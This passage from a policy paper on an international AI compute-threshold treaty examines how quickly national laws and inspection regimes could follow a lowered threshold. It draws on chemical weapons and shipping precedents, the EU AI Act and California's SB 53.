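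Under an ordinary treaty, the other parties could respond to a serious breach by suspending their duties towards the offender but not towards everyone else. The International Law Commission describes this option for treaties applied provisionally. It suits trade, where a country can withdraw a benefit from one partner at a time, but not a pause on training. If the United States broke the pause, China could not resume training towards the United States alone, and releasing China from the order would end the pause for most of the world's remaining computing power.

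In sixty days, a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at full speed could also complete five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the models would still exist after the order ended. The clause could forbid companies in other member states from using any model trained in defiance of an order, which would reduce the commercial reward for defiance but not the military one.

The short first stage gives a leading state less reason to refuse. If American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke assumes, China might close less than a third of the gap by refusing to comply for 60 days while American companies waited. An American government could perhaps accept that risk if it took the warning seriously. But if China refused for 240 days, it could close the whole gap. Leading states are therefore more likely to comply during the first 60 days than after the order is confirmed, and the treaty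 should let them see the evidence from both tests before the vote on day 60.

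## How long national law and inspection take to catch up

An emergency order could lower an AI treaty's compute threshold within 72 hours, but it would bind governments rather than companies. In many countries, a treaty rule does not bind companies until the legislature passes a statute or a minister issues a regulation.

Some constitutions make a treaty part of national law as soon as it enters into force. Even in those countries, the government usually needs a statute before it can fine or prosecute anyone, because treaties rarely set penalties.

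### The 2020 chemical list in three countries

The novichok additions to the Chemical Weapons Convention allow a fair comparison between parties, because all of them had the same text and the same 193 days to prepare, from the vote in November 2019 until the additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

Australia met the date, with its new chemical weapons regulations and import rules both starting on 7 June, according to the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. Officials had asked industry and government about the chemicals and found that nobody in Australia had ever had an interest in making or using them. A country with AI developers would get a very different answer if it asked about a lower compute threshold.

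Canada acted early. In March 2020, Lester's *Canada makes Novichok subject to export controls* reported that the government had added the four new categories to its national list. The Canada Treaty Series date of 5 February 2021 is therefore a poor guide to when Canadian law changed.

Britain was slower to change its import controls. The Department for International Trade's *Notice to Importers 2943* (2020) added the agents from 31 December 2020, which was 207 days after the treaty change took effect and 400 days after the vote.

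The legal procedure was fast, and most of the delay came before anyone used it. An order from 1954 bans all imports, and a general licence allows everything except the goods it names. The government can therefore restrict a product by rewriting the licence, without going to Parliament. An official signed the new version on 22 December, and it took effect nine days later. The version it replaced dated from April 2020, almost five months after the vote, so officials had already passed up one chance to add the chemicals.

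The gap in import controls probably did little harm. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Annual Report for 2020 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2021) records no transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals involving the UK that year, though any smuggling would have gone undeclared.

It is less clear when British law on possession changed. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* makes it an offence to possess or use a Schedule 1 chemical without a licence. It defines these chemicals by reference to the convention's list, which it reprints "for ease of reference". If the definition refers to the list as amended, the novichok agents came under the Act automatically. But section 36 lets a minister update the Act by order when the convention changes, which suggests that its drafters did not expect it to update automatically. The government's licensing rules now cover all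 four new entries, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. An AI statute should state which version of the treaty's annex applies, because a company could otherwise spend millions on a training run without knowing whether it was legal.

### Thirteen overdue shipping instruments

Shipping treaties show how far national law can fall behind an opt-out procedure that works well between states. In 2021 Britain's Department for Transport found that it still had to make 13 sets of regulations to bring international shipping rules into national law. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *22nd Report of Session 2022–23* (2022) called the delays "unacceptably long". By December 2022 four of the 13 were in force and three more were about to take effect.

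The department promised to finish by the end of 2023, but its regulations on carrying cargoes did not appear until 2024. In November 2024 a transport minister, Hendy (2024), wrote that UK law now contained every international measure identified in 2021. Clearing the backlog therefore took about three years, on top of each rule's existing delay.

The regulations on fire protection were especially late. Parallel Parliament's *Merchant Shipping (Fire Protection) Regulations 2023 Debate* (2023) records a motion by Baroness Scott of Needham Market regretting "a 20-year delay" in implementing international safety resolutions. That is about thirteen times the shortest timetable for amending the ship safety convention. The department published the draft on 22 November 2022, but the House of Lords did not debate it until 161 days later.

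Unrelated events can also make a government late. Officials planned to present one rule change, covering barges without engines or crew, in time for its international start date of 1 November 2022. National mourning for Queen Elizabeth II delayed this until 5 December.

A minister defending the backlog in July 2022 argued that many of the ships were international and would follow the rules anyway, according to Parallel Parliament's *Merchant Shipping (Additional Safety Measures for Bulk Carriers) Regulations 2022* (2022). This is plausible, because foreign ports inspect visiting ships. Data centres don't move between countries, so an AI company whose home country was late to adopt the rules would feel much less pressure to comply early.

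Other countries have similar problems. The IMO has audited 94 per cent of its member states since audits became mandatory in 2016, and it reports recurring weaknesses in how they implement its rules. The audits give governments some reason to catch up. British officials worried that a poor result could lead to more frequent inspections of British ships. An AI treaty could require similar audits of national law, though they would detect a delay only after it had begun.

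### Laws that update themselves

Britain addresses the backlog through ambulatory reference, in which national law refers to a treaty text as amended from time to time, so the law changes when the treaty does. A section of Britain's main shipping statute, *Power to make ambulatory references to international instruments*, allows ministers to write regulations this way.

At least five of the 13 overdue sets of regulations now work like this, including those on fire protection, where Britain had been twenty years late. New international fire safety rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and became British law the same day, as a minister announced in a written statement (Mather, in *Changes to international maritime law*).

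The method does not cover every shipping treaty. Amendments to the convention on seafarers' working conditions (MLC 2006) took effect internationally on 23 December 2024. *MIN 714 (M) Amendment 1 proposed implementation of the MLC 2006*, a government notice updated 336 days later, still described British implementation as a proposal and imposed no legal duty on ships in UK waters to meet the new requirements.

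One objection is that the law changes without a vote in Parliament. Ministers have promised to inform Parliament of these changes, which is why Mather made the statement. But he made it on 16 December 2025, only 16 days before most of the changes took effect and more than five months after Britain's last chance to reject the ship safety amendments on the list.

Few legislators would mind an amendment taking effect without their vote if it concerned how reliably a lifejacket turns an unconscious person face up. But a cut in the compute threshold could end a company's main project, and defenders of explicit consent would reasonably expect a debate before the objection window closed. National law could adopt the treaty only as it stood on a fixed date, as Congress did for methyl bromide. That would guarantee legislators a vote on later amendments but lose the speed of the opt-out procedure.

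National law could change quickly and legislators could still have a say if ministers had to notify them on the day of the treaty vote. The new limit would become national law automatically unless legislators voted against it before the objection window closed. If they voted against it, the government would have to send an objection to the depositary so that the country would not be in breach of the treaty. This would work only if legislators could schedule a vote within the window, which would be hard if it lasted 90 days and fell over a summer recess.

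### How the EU and California update their AI laws

The EU already uses a similar procedure for AI. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models have extra duties, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the legislature has given it.

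Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and an objection from either blocks the change. If neither objects, the new threshold applies directly in all 27 member states without national legislation. When the duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP.

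An objection is harder to pass than an ordinary vote because it needs a majority of all 720 members of the European Parliament, or 361 votes, even when some members are absent. Legislators can also revoke the Commission's power, which gives them some protection against its overuse.

If a treaty body adopted a lower threshold and the Commission issued a matching delegated act on the same day, EU law could catch up in about 90 days. But the EU's present threshold only decides which developers have extra duties. A treaty threshold might ban training runs, and EU law allows the legislature to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law. Opponents could argue that the size of a ban is essential, and the Commission would then have to propose new legislation.

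California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is harder to update. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Technology must review this definition every year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. The legislature must pass a new law to make them, and Californian laws usually take effect the following January. A change recommended in January 2027 would therefore probably not bind companies until January 2028. If progress is tenfold a year, the threshold would be ten times looser by then.

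### Finding chips and installing monitors

Once a limit is in national law, inspectors still have to check that companies obey it. How much preparation this takes depends on how much of the inspection system already exists. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. Countries in a treaty would have to do most of this work once, before inspectors could reliably check its first limit.

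Later changes could be much easier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of all its computation. Each entry would show the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible, plus the code and data for research work. The company would count its chips in a common unit, sort the work into categories and publish the results, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. If such records existed and identified individual training runs, inspectors could apply a lower threshold by searching the records again.

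The records would have to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That may be good enough for their purpose of limiting the share of computation a company spends on making AI more capable, but it would not be enough for a training threshold. In a company with 100,000 H100s, 6 per cent is 6,000 chips, which at full speed could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about two days.

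Auditors must also confirm that a company has no computing power outside its records. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on this, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on hidden chips. If a treaty lowered its limit on unmonitored clusters from sixteen H100-equivalents to eight, inspectors would have to search for many small clusters that nobody had needed to register before.

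There are few good estimates of how long the technical work would take. Avellar and Grunewald studied chip-tracking methods that governments could introduce within about a year. A complete system between rivals would probably take longer, since Shih and colleagues think verification methods still need more research and testing. Recruiting and training inspectors might take six months, and could happen while technicians installed equipment. These figures are rough, and a government that did not trust the equipment could easily take longer.

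Treaties can allow for this delay by giving new equipment a later deadline. One of the shipping amendments that became British law in January 2026 requires better ventilation in enclosed lifeboats, but only in boats installed from 2029. An AI treaty could similarly make a lower threshold binding at once and give data centres another year to install new monitors. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on company records and site visits.

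Unexpected events can disrupt inspections. The novichok agents joined the chemical list during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the OPCW suspended most of its inspections. It carried out only two in the UK in 2020, down from nine in 2019, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy.

### A calendar for one AI rule change

Suppose the 60-party treaty adopts a lower compute threshold on day 0 and the change binds governments on day 90. The table compares a country whose law automatically follows treaty amendments (ambulatory reference) with two that need new national rules. One of those two takes 193 days from the vote, as Australia did for the chemical list, and the other takes 400 days, as Britain did for its import controls. If the change needs new monitoring equipment, installing it takes a year.

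| Days after the treaty vote | Ambulatory reference | Australian pace | British pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold binds the government | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| The threshold binds companies | 90 | 193 | 400 |
| Inspectors can check it, if installation starts at the vote | 365 | 365 | 400 |
| Inspectors can check it, if installation waits for national law | 455 | 558 | 765 |

If inspectors can use existing records, only the first two rows matter, and national law is the slowest step in any country that needs a new regulation. If that country moved at the British pace and progress were tenfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would already be too small by the time it first bound a company. Shortening the treaty step from 90 days to 45 would not make the cut bind companies any sooner.

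If the change needs new equipment, installation usually takes longest. Ambulatory reference then helps mainly by giving inspectors legal authority sooner. In the bottom row, it saves 310 days compared with the British pace.

National law may take more or less time to catch up for AI than it did in the chemical cases. Australia timed its regulations to take effect at the same time as the treaty change and might have finished them sooner if necessary. But neither country had an industry lobbying against the new chemical controls, whereas AI companies would probably lobby against a lower threshold.

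Treaty drafters could avoid much of the national delay by requiring each state to pass an enabling law before it joined. The law could work like Britain's import licence. It would ban training runs above a low level, such as 10²² FLOP, unless a licence allowed them, and a general licence would allow runs up to the treaty's current threshold. When the treaty changed, a regulator could rewrite the licence within days. Legislators would set the limits of the regulator's power at the start. For example, they could let it cut the threshold tenfold but require a vote on any larger cut.
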